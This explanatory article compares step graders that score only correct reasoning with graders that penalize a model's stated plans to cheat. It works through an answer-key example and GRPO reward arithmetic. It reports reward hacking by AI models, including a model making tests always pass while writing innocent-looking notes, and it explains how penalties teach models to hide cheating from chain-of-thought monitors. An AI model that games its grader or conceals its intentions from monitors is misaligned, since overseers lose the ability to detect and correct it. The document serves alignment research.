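# Rewarding correct reasoning steps versus penalizing stated intentions to cheat

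## What is being graded when a model's reasoning is rewarded?

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes while it works on a task, before or between its answers and actions. Users first found that models gave better answers when prompted to think out loud, and developers have since trained reasoning models to write at length before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from several AI companies and research institutes, explains why the text affects the result. In the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models at the time, information from later layers can return to earlier layers only through the text that the model has already written. Any long enough series of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. The chain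 of thought is still an incomplete record, because some of the computation stays inside the network.

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader assigns each attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. This procedure does not require the model to know what the reward is or to want it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats the method as a framework for sequential decisions with delayed consequences. A long calculation fits that description because an error on the second line may show only in the last one. The grader can be a person or a short program that compares an answer with a stored solution. It can also be another language model that reads a transcript of the attempt and produces a score that feeds into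 the reward. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) discusses training runs that used this kind of grader ("CoT" stands for chain of thought).

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or the result of the actions. A step reward, usually called a "process reward" in the literature, depends on the content of the written reasoning. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on using both at once, defines the outcome reward as a single number for a task and a complete attempt at it, and a process reward as a score for one step, given the task and the steps before it. Outcome rewards are reliable as long as the answer checker is, but they don't show which steps helped. Process rewards do, but they usually come from a trained model, which can be biased and open to exploitation.

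The term "process reward" covers a wide range of practices. Korbak and colleagues list training a model to shorten its reasoning, use valid steps, follow a certain style and leave out offensive content. Penalizing a model for writing down a plan to cheat is another such practice. All of these score the reasoning, so it is easy to talk about them as if they were the same.

### Four attempts at one problem

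Suppose a model must add all the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The multiples of 3 sum to 1,683 and the multiples of 5 to 1,050. The multiples of 15 appear in both lists and sum to 315, so the answer is 1,683 + 1,050 − 315 = 2,418. The model can run commands on a computer that contains a file with the answer key. It is told to compute the number, and opening the file is not part of the task.

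| Attempt | What the model writes | What it does | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adds 1,683 and 1,050 and forgets the overlap | Works honestly | 2,733 (wrong) |
| B | Notes that multiples of 15 appear in both lists, then writes that it will read the answer key | Reads the key | 2,418 (right) |
| C | Notes that multiples of 15 appear in both lists and does not mention the key | Reads the key | 2,418 (right) |
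| D | Adds 1,683 and 1,050 and subtracts 315 | Works honestly | 2,418 (right) |

Attempts B and C are small cases of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the intended task. Real cases are similar. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model that was given the task of completing a codebase so that all the tests passed. The model wrote that it could define a function that always skips the tests, then added it to the project.

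An outcome grader receives only the final number, so it fails attempt A and passes the other three. It cannot distinguish the honest derivation in D from the copied answers in B and C. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an early comparison of outcome and process supervision in mathematics, identifies the main weakness of final-answer checking as false positives of this general kind, in which a solution passes without deserving to.

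A correctness-only grader scores the logical or mathematical validity of each reasoning step. In attempt A, it accepts the two sums but rejects the conclusion that their total is the answer. In attempt D, it accepts every step. The only mathematical content in attempts B and C is one true remark about the multiples of 15, followed by a number with no derivation. How harshly a grader treats the missing derivation depends on how its developers label steps. But the sentence "I will read the answer key" makes no mathematical claim, so a grader that scores only validity cannot mark it right or wrong and should score B and C alike.

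An intention-penalizing grader searches the same text for a stated plan to cheat or deceive. It finds one in attempt B and lowers the reward, but it finds none in A, C or D, so attempt C passes along with the honest ones. This assumes that the grader reads only the chain of thought. A grader that also read the commands could detect that attempt C opened the file, but it would then be penalizing the cheating directly. When OpenAI tested a penalty on stated plans, it deliberately withheld the actions from the grader to study supervision of the reasoning in isolation.

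Actual graders may be mixed, meaning that their scores depend on validity and also, by design or by accident, on other features of the text, such as tone, length or apparent honesty.

### The act, the intention and the sentence

Three things are present in attempt B, and ordinary speech runs them together. The act is the opening of the file. The intention is the plan that leads to the act, in whatever form the model's computation carries it. The statement is a string of words in the chain of thought. An observer can see the act, if someone logs the commands, and can see the statement. The intention is always an inference. (Whether "intention" is the right word for a process inside a neural network is a question that can stay open here, since all that the argument needs is some computation that selects the cheating action.)

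Each of the three can occur without the others. Attempt C has the act without the statement, and OpenAI published a real example of this. A model trained with a penalty for stating plans to cheat wrote several lines of plausible debugging notes about which function might be increasing a counter by mistake. It then replaced the check in the test with an instruction that does nothing, so the test could not fail.

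A model can also state an intention to cheat without leaving a cheat in its final work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat. Some of Sol's attempts drew suspicion partly because its reasoning contained hacks that it had tried and then reverted, but these attempts were ultimately counted as honest. Penalizing such reasoning would punish a model that had considered cheating and given it up. The system card also concedes that it would be hard to tell conclusively from a model's actions alone whether a poor result was a plain failure or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in an evaluation.

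Models can also describe similar workarounds more or less openly. On the same coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra often presented a workaround as normal restructuring of code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment. Still, a grader that reacts to wording would treat the two models quite differently, even though they were doing much the same thing.

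Despite its name, an intention-penalizing grader therefore penalizes the statement of an intention rather than the intention itself. The developer hopes that penalizing the statement will also change the model's plan, and so its actions. The model may move from attempt B toward attempt D, or at least toward A. But it may also move toward attempt C, which satisfies this grader just as well and lets the model keep the same final answer.

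### Why a developer would want the sentence to stay

A monitor is a model or person that reads a model's reasoning or actions to detect misbehavior. A language model used as a monitor is also a grader when its verdict changes the reward, even if its instructions stay the same.

A model's chain of thought can be very useful for monitoring. OpenAI gave GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, a simple prompt and had it read a reasoning model's attempts during training. GPT-4o caught far more hacks when it could read the chain of thought along with the actions than when it saw only the actions. In the same training run, the reasoning model discovered two hacks that worked in nearly all of the training environments, and the developers fixed the flaw behind each hack once they noticed it. In the worked example, a developer can likewise learn from attempt B that the answer key is within the model's reach,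 and fix the problem by moving the file.

The case for reading a model's reasoning gets stronger as the work gets longer. OpenAI gives the example of a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code, which a reviewer might never find from the code alone but could find at once if the model had written down what it was doing. Korbak and colleagues add that the reasoning can give an early view of a model's goals, before it has taken any harmful action. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would likely have caught this had it been running, though this is a judgment after the fact that nobody can test. Reasoning is most useful when the action looks innocent. It may add less for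 grossly destructive actions, since OpenAI reports that for many types of severe misbehavior the actions are incriminating enough on their own.

Korbak and colleagues argue that a model may state an intent to misbehave in its chain of thought because a pure outcome reward puts no pressure on that text except to help produce a good answer. No grader reads the chain of thought, so it can contain things that a developer would punish in the answer itself.

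Researchers use the term monitorability for how well a monitor can predict a property of a model's behavior, such as cheating, from its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) sets the strict condition that whenever a model carries out a misaligned action that requires reasoning, the incriminating part of that reasoning must appear in the text in a form the monitor can read. The paper distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness, the broader question of whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. A chain of thought can omit much of that reasoning and still contain the one fact a monitor needs. Evaluators compare the monitor's verdicts with known facts about what the model did, and they count both the cheating it catches and the honest work it clears. A monitor that flagged all four attempts in the table would catch B and C, but it would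 be useless because it would not distinguish them from the other two.

Obfuscation is misbehavior that continues after the reasoning stops revealing it to a monitor. Over a training run, attempts like B would give way to attempts like C if the model were obfuscating, and to attempts like D if it were really improving. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought can't distinguish the two, because in both cases it stops flagging misbehavior. The main reason for caution about penalizing stated plans is that the penalties can remove the evidence a developer would need to find out whether they had worked. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls preserving chain-of-thought monitorability a core goal of the company's research program.

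### The claim

The claim under examination is that, if an attempt's actions and final answer stay the same, removing the sentence that states a plan to cheat raises its reward under an intention-penalizing grader but not under a correctness-only grader. The comparison is between attempts B and C. "Incentive" here refers only to this difference in reward, not to what a model wants or understands.

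In *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, a post by Google DeepMind researchers, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) come closest to drawing this distinction. They hold that rewarding logically sound derivations supports transparent reasoning, and that penalizing talk of cheating works against it when cheating earns the outcome reward. They expect the reward for sound derivations to improve monitorability, not merely leave it unharmed. Davies and Bearman agree about penalties, writing that training which penalizes specific content in the reasoning creates pressure to hide bad intentions instead of changing the behavior. There is less agreement about rewarding sound steps. Korbak and colleagues warn that optimizing for things like valid reasoning steps, style or the absence of offensive content might make the reasoning a less faithful record of how the model reaches its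 decisions. They also allow that process supervision could make models reason in safer ways, and they ask for more research on the tradeoff.

Even if the claim is true as stated, a model with "no incentive to hide" a plan may still leave it out of the text for reasons unrelated to a grader of reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant pressure from direct grading of the chain of thought was at work in GPT-6 Astra's training, yet it reports a substantial decrease in monitorability, due mostly to chains of thought that are shorter, less informative and sometimes empty. Korbak and colleagues help explain how this can happen by distinguishing hard tasks, where a model may need to reason in writing, from easy ones, where it merely tends to. Opening a file and copying a number is easy, so the model in attempt B writes down its plan only because it tends to, and that tendency can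 fade even if no grader has penalized it.

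## How does a correctness-only step grader work?

Most correctness-only graders are process reward models, which are language models trained to predict whether each step of a solution is correct. Developers need a large set of labeled steps to train one, and a rule for combining its step scores into a single number. Of the choices they make along the way, the most important here is how to treat sentences with no mathematics in them, because this determines whether the finished grader ignores a stated plan to cheat or penalizes it.

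### Splitting a solution and labeling the steps

The usual way to split a solution into steps is at the line breaks. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treated each line as one step, and the experiments in *Let's Verify Step by Step* did the same. Lines are a rough unit, though, because a single written step often substitutes a value, introduces a new fact and changes the goal all at once, as *FaithSieve* (2026), a paper on evaluating proofs, points out. Its method keeps one label per step but breaks the step into smaller moves for checking. Each move leads from one proof state (the assumptions available so far and the current goal) to the next. Plans raise the same difficulty. If a model writes on one line that multiples of 15 appear in both lists and that it will now read the answer key, the true statement and the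 plan to cheat share a label.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to find the first step with a "major mistake", meaning a step that expressed incorrect information or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every step before the first major mistake counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. After removing unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems, the researchers had 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

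Annotators found some solutions much harder to judge than others. On the training problems, which the researchers had chosen because the model usually got them wrong, two annotators agreed on the first incorrect step 92% of the time. On the evaluation solutions, which all had correct final answers, they agreed 87% of the time on whether the whole reasoning was correct. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.915 on the training problems but only 0.34 on the evaluation solutions. Uesato and colleagues suggest that solutions with wrong answers usually contain a clear mistake, while errors in solutions with right answers can be subtle. Attempts B and C in the worked example both end in the right answer.

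OpenAI collected far more labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Its dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems from MATH. Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label let OpenAI wait until it computed scores to decide how to treat ambiguous steps. In the main phase, labelers stopped at the first negative step, and OpenAI used its best grader so far to choose which solutions they labeled next.

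### From step scores to one number

A process reward model takes the problem and the solution up to a given step, then estimates the probability that the step is correct. In the DeepMind experiments, it did this by predicting the word "correct" or "incorrect" after every step.

The step probabilities are then combined into one score for the solution. If a solution has ten steps and the grader gives each a score of 0.95, the product is about 0.60, while the minimum and the average are both 0.95. If one of those scores drops to 0.10, the product falls to 0.06 and the minimum to 0.10, but the average is still 0.87, because the good steps make up for the bad one. The product avoids this problem, but it also lowers the scores of long solutions that contain no errors. OpenAI used the product. It also tested both the product and the minimum with neutral labels counted as either positive or negative,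 and the results of the four combinations were within one percentage point of each other.

The product has a natural interpretation. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, write *h(t)* for the probability that an attempt goes wrong at step *t*, given that it had not gone wrong before. The probability that it survives all *T* steps is then

*S(T)* = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h(T)*).

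The reward for step *t* is log(1 − *h(t)*), so the step rewards add up to log *S(T)*. A developer can use *S(T)* to rank finished solutions and the individual step rewards to train a model.

No way of combining step scores will reveal a missing step. *LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system for checking natural-language proofs, reports an expert review of 137 proofs, 24 of which contained only correct steps but were incomplete. OpenAI's instructions to its labelers required the final answer to follow clearly from the reasoning before it. If the solution was incomplete, the labeler was to mark the last step bad even when the number was right. Attempts B and C would both lose points under this rule because neither derives 2,418, so the rule doesn't distinguish between them.

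### Choosing a solution is different from training a model

A developer can use a step grader without training anything on its scores. The model writes many solutions, the grader ranks them, and the user sees the top-ranked one. The grader gives the model an incentive only when a developer trains the model on the scores, because ranking leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

Uesato and colleagues tried both uses on a 70-billion-parameter model. In each case below, the model first learned to imitate human-written solutions and later wrote 96 solutions per test problem. "Reasoning error" is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step.

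| How the step grader was used | Reasoning error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (most common answer wins) | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| To select a solution | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| To train the model and then to select | 3.8% | 12.9% |

Most of the improvement came from selection. The small difference between the last two rows means little because the reasoning-error figures are noisy. The second figure ranges from 0.5% to 6.5%, depending on whether both annotators or only one had to find an error for it to count.

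To generate training data, the model proposed 96 candidates for each next step, and the grader picked the one with the highest score until the solution was finished. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the finished solutions. This training reduced final-answer error from 41.1% to 34.4% when the model wrote only one solution, without the grader selecting steps.

A grader that had learned only from final answers did about as well in both roles. Its judgments of individual steps matched the human step labels 85% of the time, more often than they matched the final-answer labels it had learned from (77%). The researchers think recognizing a correct step may be easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this result may not hold outside mathematics, because in mathematics bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer. It would be unwise to rely on this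 result for attempts B and C, where a copied answer is right with no reasoning behind it.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* tested OpenAI's grader only on choosing among finished solutions. For each of 500 test problems, the grader chose from up to 1,860 solutions, and its choice was correct for 78.2% of the problems. A grader trained on final answers chose correctly for 72.4%, and taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. OpenAI did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions. OpenAI's announcement of these results, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), also claimed that training on human-approved reasoning has an alignment benefit, but choosing among finished solutions could not test that claim.

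More recent work often uses one grader for several tasks. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to pick among finished solutions, decide which partial solutions to extend, and provide the reward in reinforcement learning. They found that earlier step graders were prone to reward hacking in reinforcement learning, with rewards rising while accuracy fell.

### How developers get labels and grades now

Human labels are expensive, and *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes hiring experts to annotate steps as difficult to scale. Many developers instead use Monte Carlo estimation. They have a model finish a partial solution many times, then label the latest step by how often the continuations reach the known answer.

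Monte Carlo estimation labels a step by how likely it is to lead to the right answer. The undated blog post *Process Reward Models* distinguishes this from whether the step is true, and calls confusing the two the most common conceptual error in the field. A true but useless remark would get a poor label. If the continuations can open files, nearly every one that starts from "I will read the answer key" will end in 2,418, and that sentence will get an excellent label. Zhang and colleagues' training rule has a similar consequence, since it treats any solution with a correct final answer as free of wrong steps. Their training data came from ordinary mathematics problems, so the case is hypothetical there. But on tasks where a model can reach the answer key, a grader built this way could end up favoring the plan to cheat.

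Monte Carlo labels are also noisy, because a model can reach the right answer through incorrect steps. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Monte Carlo labels produced worse graders than labels from humans or from a language model acting as judge. Its researchers then kept only the examples where Monte Carlo estimation and the language model agreed on the location of the error, about 40% of the original 860,000. A grader trained on these found errors roughly as well as one trained on the language model's labels for the full set. *SCAN* (2025) describes learning from a larger model's labels as distilling that model's ability to detect errors into a smaller grader. The smaller grader presumably also learns to label sentences that are not mathematics as the larger model would.

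Other developers have a language model grade complete proofs. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), researchers trained one model to find problems in proofs, added a second check on whether those problems were real, and used the resulting grades to train the model that writes the proofs. Using a lot of computation at test time, the system reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) gives the grader the problem, a reference solution, a seven-point marking scheme and the proof. The prompt leaves out any thinking the model did before writing the proof, so the grader evaluates an output more than a chain of thought.

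These graders are still too lenient. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested whether models could judge advanced proofs, give the right reason, and locate the error. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, correctly rejected 55.8% of the invalid proofs by this standard. gpt-oss-120b accepted more than 95% of the valid proofs but rejected only 32.0% of the invalid ones.

### What happens to a sentence with no mathematics in it

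The plan in attempt B contains no mathematical claim, but the grading procedure still has to handle it because it is part of the solution.

One option is to skip the plan to cheat. *Safe* (2025) translates steps into theorems for a proof checker. Its prompt instructs a language model to answer "False" for any simple step that needs no verification, but requires a check of every numerical operation. The plan in attempt B contains no calculation or mathematical leap, so it would probably be marked "False" and go ungraded. *LeanPRM* (2026) excludes such sentences by requiring the text of its labeled proofs to explain only the mathematics. A grader trained on those proofs would have had no examples of a plan to cheat, so it is hard to predict how it would score one.

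The sentence would pass as correct under a literal reading of the DeepMind study's definition of a major mistake, because it states nothing false and the model can still reach the right solution without undoing it. But annotators do not always apply a definition so literally. One annotator failed a solution for having a blank step before the final answer, although Uesato and colleagues considered the solution correct. Such an annotator might well fail a solution for a remark about an answer key too.

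OpenAI's instructions for PRM800K are more detailed, and they could support either a neutral or a bad label for a stated intention to cheat. Labelers can mark a sentence neutral if it is reasonable but adds nothing, such as encouragement or a complaint that the problem is hard. In one labeled solution, the model begins by writing that it wants to find the largest positive integer that divides two given numbers. The labeler marked this stated intention neutral because it makes no progress. But labelers are also supposed to mark a step bad if it is off-topic, suggests something unreasonable for the problem, or refers to an outside link that the solution relies on. A plan to take the answer from a file resembles all of these. The instructions do not discuss cheating, but a conscientious labeler would probably mark the sentence bad and stop there. Tone can also affect the label, since a friendly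 interjection can be neutral or bad depending on whether it seems out of place.

To illustrate how much this choice matters, suppose a grader gives 0.98 to the true remark about multiples of 15 and 0.40 to the answer given without a derivation. These scores are invented. Attempt C consists of these two steps, and attempt B has the plan between them.

| Attempt and treatment of the plan | Score of the plan | Product | Minimum | Average |
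|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, which contains no plan | none | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| B, plan skipped | none | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| B, plan neutral and counted as correct | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| B, plan marked bad | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.48 |

If the grader skips the plan, B and C get the same score. If it treats the plan as neutral and counts neutral steps as correct, B scores slightly lower than C when step scores are multiplied, but higher when they are averaged, because any harmless sentence dilutes the weak final step. If it treats the plan as a bad step, B scores far below C, although both attempts open the same file and give the same answer. Used as a training reward, this last version would favor leaving the plan out, so it would penalize stated intentions even though its developers had asked only for correct steps.

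Counting neutral steps as incorrect would have much the same effect. In OpenAI's comparison, that choice hardly changed how often the grader picked a correct solution, so a developer who tracked only accuracy might not notice how it affects the scoring of stated plans. A developer can check this directly by grading the same attempt with and without the sentence that states the plan, then comparing the scores.

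### Proof checkers and language-model graders

A formal proof checker always passes this check because it cannot respond to what a plan means. In Lean, the most common one in this research, a proof is a program made of small commands called tactics, and software checks each one by fixed rules. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses the verdicts in training. Any tactic that does not appear in Lean's error log counts as a verified step, even if it brings the proof no closer to completion or a later tactic fails. A model could write a plan to cheat into such a proof only as a comment, which Lean ignores. Plain English outside a comment would cause an error and could change the score, regardless of what it said.

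A stated plan to cheat can influence a language-model grader's scores, because the plan is part of the text the grader reads. Telling the grader to grade only the mathematics may not prevent this. Even if it doesn't score the plan itself, it still reads the plan when it scores the next step. The grader that Zhang and colleagues built takes the question and all the steps so far as its input. It might accept 2,418 as a plausible result after a remark about multiples of 15, yet score it lower right after a remark about an answer key. In that case the second row of the table would no longer match the first. A developer could delete such sentences before grading, but in practice another language model would often have to decide which ones to delete.

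Some of the same uncertainty returns when a language model translates steps for a proof checker. In *HERMES* (2025), one model translates each written step into Lean. The translation has to compile, and a language model then compares the original step with a version translated back into ordinary language. A plan to open a file has no obvious counterpart in Lean, so if a developer used such a system for training, whether the plan was penalized would depend on how the developer treated failed translations, not on Lean's rules.

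The model can write the Lean proof itself, which avoids translation, but this has worked badly as a way of grading reasoning. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) tested it as a baseline on logic problems, with a full Lean proof after each piece of natural-language reasoning. The model earned the reward in only 13.77% of cases on one test set and 4.35% on another. When a proof did compile, it was typically a single automated command that had little to do with the reasoning the model had written. Accuracy and the soundness of the reasoning were both lower than with a reward for the final answer alone. Lean could not detect a stated plan in this setup, but only because it never processed the chain of thought, including the mathematics that the reward was meant to improve.

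## Why would grading only correctness give a model no reason to hide a plan to cheat?

OpenAI researchers have made two claims about grading a model's reasoning that seem to conflict. *Let's Verify Step by Step* called process supervision inherently safer than outcome supervision because it directly rewards an aligned chain of thought instead of relying on outcomes as a proxy. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested a penalty on stated plans to cheat. They also count this penalty as process supervision, but they found that it can make reasoning less informative. Both claims can be true if the effect of process supervision depends on which features of the reasoning change the score.

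### The argument in symbols

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models often compares several attempts at the same problem. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used method of this kind, called GRPO. The model writes a group of attempts (64 per problem in that paper), and the algorithm computes an advantage for each one:

advantage = reward of the attempt − average reward of the group.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with other attempts at the same prompt. DeepSeekMath also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This changes the size of the advantages, but two attempts in the group with equal rewards still have equal advantages. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like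 Training* (2025) recommends dropping the division, and the calculations below leave it out.

Let *O* be the outcome reward, *V* the step score and *w* the weight that the developer gives to the step score. The total reward is

*R* = *O* + *w* × *V*.

Now take two attempts with the same actions and the same answer, whose reasoning differs only in that one contains a sentence stating the plan to cheat. *O* is the same for both, so

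*R*(with the sentence) − *R*(without it) = *w* × [*V*(with the sentence) − *V*(without it)].

If the grader gives both versions the same step score, the bracket is zero and the rewards are equal. The algorithm subtracts the same group average from each, so the advantages are equal too, and training does not favor the silent version. This holds for any *w*, including *w* = 0, where nobody grades the reasoning. A correctness-only grader therefore creates no more pressure to omit this one sentence than having no grader.

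OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* argues for *w* = 0 in more psychological terms, describing the chain of thought as a private space where training teaches the model that it can think without being punished. The calculation requires only that the model get the same reward whether it states a plan to cheat or hides it.

An intention-penalizing grader subtracts a penalty *p* when the reasoning states a plan to cheat. If two attempts differ only in whether they state the plan, the one that states it scores *p* lower, regardless of the other attempts in the group. A smaller penalty reduces this difference but does not eliminate it.

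### The four attempts with numbers

Suppose *w* = 0.5 and the correctness-only grader gives attempt A a step score of 0.8, because most of its steps are right. Suppose also that the grader is lenient, so it accepts the remark about multiples of 15 in attempts B and C despite the missing derivation and gives them the same full score as attempt D.

| Attempt | Outcome | Step score | Reward | Advantage |
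|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: honest, wrong | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.825 |
| B: states the plan, reads the key | 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | +0.275 |
| C: reads the key silently | 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | +0.275 |
| D: honest, right | 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | +0.275 |

The average reward is 1.225. Both cheats get the same positive advantage as the honest solution, so training on this group reinforces the open cheat and the silent one equally.

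Next, suppose the developer drops the step score and subtracts 1 for a stated plan.

| Attempt | Outcome | Penalty | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: honest, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B: states the plan, reads the key | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| C: reads the key silently | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
| D: honest, right | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |

This reward discourages open cheating, but it reinforces silent cheating as strongly as honest success. It also gives an honest mistake the same reward as an openly stated cheat. Baker and colleagues used a slightly different rule, which rewarded an attempt only if it passed all the tests and did not trigger the monitor. For these four attempts, their rule gives the same rewards as the table.

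Shifting from B to either C or D gains one point. Baker and colleagues note that the mix of good and bad behavior left after training can depend on which is easier to learn. Leaving out a sentence is presumably easier than learning to solve a problem that the model usually gets wrong. In their coding experiments, the penalty reduced cheating, but much of the remaining cheating was unannounced.

### A stricter grader can discourage the cheat itself

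A stricter correctness-only grader would mark B and C down for giving an answer with no derivation. If it gives each a step score of 0.4, their rewards fall to 1.2 and the group average falls to 1.075. The advantages become −0.675 for A, +0.125 for B and C, and +0.425 for D. Training now favors the honest solution over both cheats, and B and C still receive equal rewards.

Raising *w* strengthens this effect. In this group, each cheat has an advantage of 0.25 − 0.25*w*, which is negative when *w* is greater than 1. At *w* = 2, both cheats have an advantage of −0.25, while D has +0.95. The grader then discourages cheating without giving the model a reason to leave out the plan.

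This works less well on problems that the model cannot solve honestly. Without attempt D, the group contains only an honest failure and two cheats, and the cheats keep a positive advantage until *w* exceeds 2.5. A weight that high mostly trains the model to satisfy the step grader, which causes other problems.

### What equal rewards do over a whole run

Many training setups include a term that keeps the model close to a reference model, often the one from the start of training. If β is the strength of this term, the policy that best balances it against the reward gives each attempt a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(*R*/β). For attempts B and C,

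*P*(B)/*P*(C) = [*P*ref(B)/*P*ref(C)] × exp[(*R*(B) − *R*(C))/β].

With a correctness-only grader, the two rewards are equal and the last factor is 1. If the reference model writes down its plan in nine of every ten cheats, the trained model does too, even if it cheats far more often. With a penalty of 1 and β = 0.25, the last factor is about 0.018. The ratio of open to silent cheats then falls from 9 to about 0.16, so only about 14% of cheats still come with a stated plan. A smaller β makes the drop larger, and *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04.

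Real training only approximates this ideal policy, but *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) provides some evidence that trained models behave roughly as such arithmetic predicts. Its researchers simulated hacking monitors that made random errors, then trained models with penalties based on the monitors' verdicts. With a 90% accurate monitor, hacking had an expected reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem. The models' performance after training matched the expected values.

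Real monitors with the same or higher accuracy did no better than these simulated ones, and sometimes did worse. The researchers attribute this to random errors having no pattern for a model to learn. A grader that reads only the chain of thought and looks for stated plans makes errors in a very simple pattern, because it misses every cheat the model does not mention.

### What the argument assumes

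The tie between B and C depends on four assumptions. The most obvious is that the grader gives the same score with and without the sentence. Labeling the sentence "correct" may not ensure this. In the step-reward version of GRPO, a step grader scores every step, and the algorithm subtracts the average score of all the steps in the group. Each word's advantage is the sum of these adjusted scores from its own step onward. An above-average score for the plan to cheat therefore raises the advantage of everything the model wrote before it, and a below-average score lowers it. The plan has no effect only if the grader skips it or gives it the average score.

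Step graders also differ in how much one added sentence changes their scores. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) inserted unsupported assumptions into solutions to mathematics problems. This lowered the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by 0.78 on average, but the score from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B by only 0.15. An unsupported assumption is a mathematical flaw, so a good grader should lower its score. The study didn't test inserting a plan to cheat, so its results don't show how either grader would score one.

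The argument also assumes that the cheat does not appear in the reasoning as an invalid step. Suppose attempt B continued, "The key gives 2,418, so the answer is 2,418." A strict grader could reject this inference, since a file's contents do not prove a sum. The model would then score higher by copying the number and writing a plausible calculation around it. A grader that scores only validity would therefore reward the model for hiding the cheat, even though it never penalized the plan.

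The argument also holds only if length and style do not affect training. Tiwari and colleagues found that rephrasing existing solutions or making them wordier changed both graders' average scores by 0.03 or less. But training can exploit weaknesses in a grader that such tests miss. After the researchers trained a model on scores from a smaller Skywork grader, the model's solutions to new problems scored 0.641 on average, compared with 0.246 before training. Rephrasing them without changing the mathematics reduced the average to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from style.

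A solution's length can similarly affect its reward. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes training with a reward weighted 40% on the average step score and 60% on the grader's overall verdict. The number of steps rose steadily because the grader caught only a few of the errors in long solutions.

Even when no grader scores length, it may still affect training through the algorithm. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* notes that standard GRPO divides each attempt's update by its length. If attempt C has 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) and attempt B has 50, each token in C is reinforced 25% more strongly, although both attempts have the same positive advantage. When attempts have a negative advantage, the bias favors longer ones, because each of their tokens is discouraged less. The paper removes the bias by dropping the division by length, which would also restore the tie between B and C.

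The remaining assumption is that stating the plan does not change what the model does. This is often false, and the effect of stating the plan can help keep it in the text.

### When writing the plan makes the cheat more likely

A language model chooses each new word based on the text so far, so a written plan can influence the action that follows. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a model writes that a task seems hard and that it will try to skip some of the tests. Skipping the tests is then a more natural continuation than writing a real solution.

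Suppose a model cheats 90% of the time after writing such a plan and 20% of the time otherwise. Cheating always gives the right answer, while honest work succeeds 35% of the time. The expected outcome reward is

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.935 with the plan, and

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.48 without it.

Writing the plan raises the expected reward by 0.455, so training on outcomes reinforces it. In general, the gain is (*q*₁ − *q*₀)(1 − *s*), where *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the chances of cheating with and without the plan and *s* is the success rate of honest work. The gain is zero if honest work always succeeds. It is negative if writing the plan makes cheating less likely, for instance because the model tends to reconsider afterward. Adding a grader that scores only correctness doesn't change the gain, as long as its average score is the same with and without the plan.

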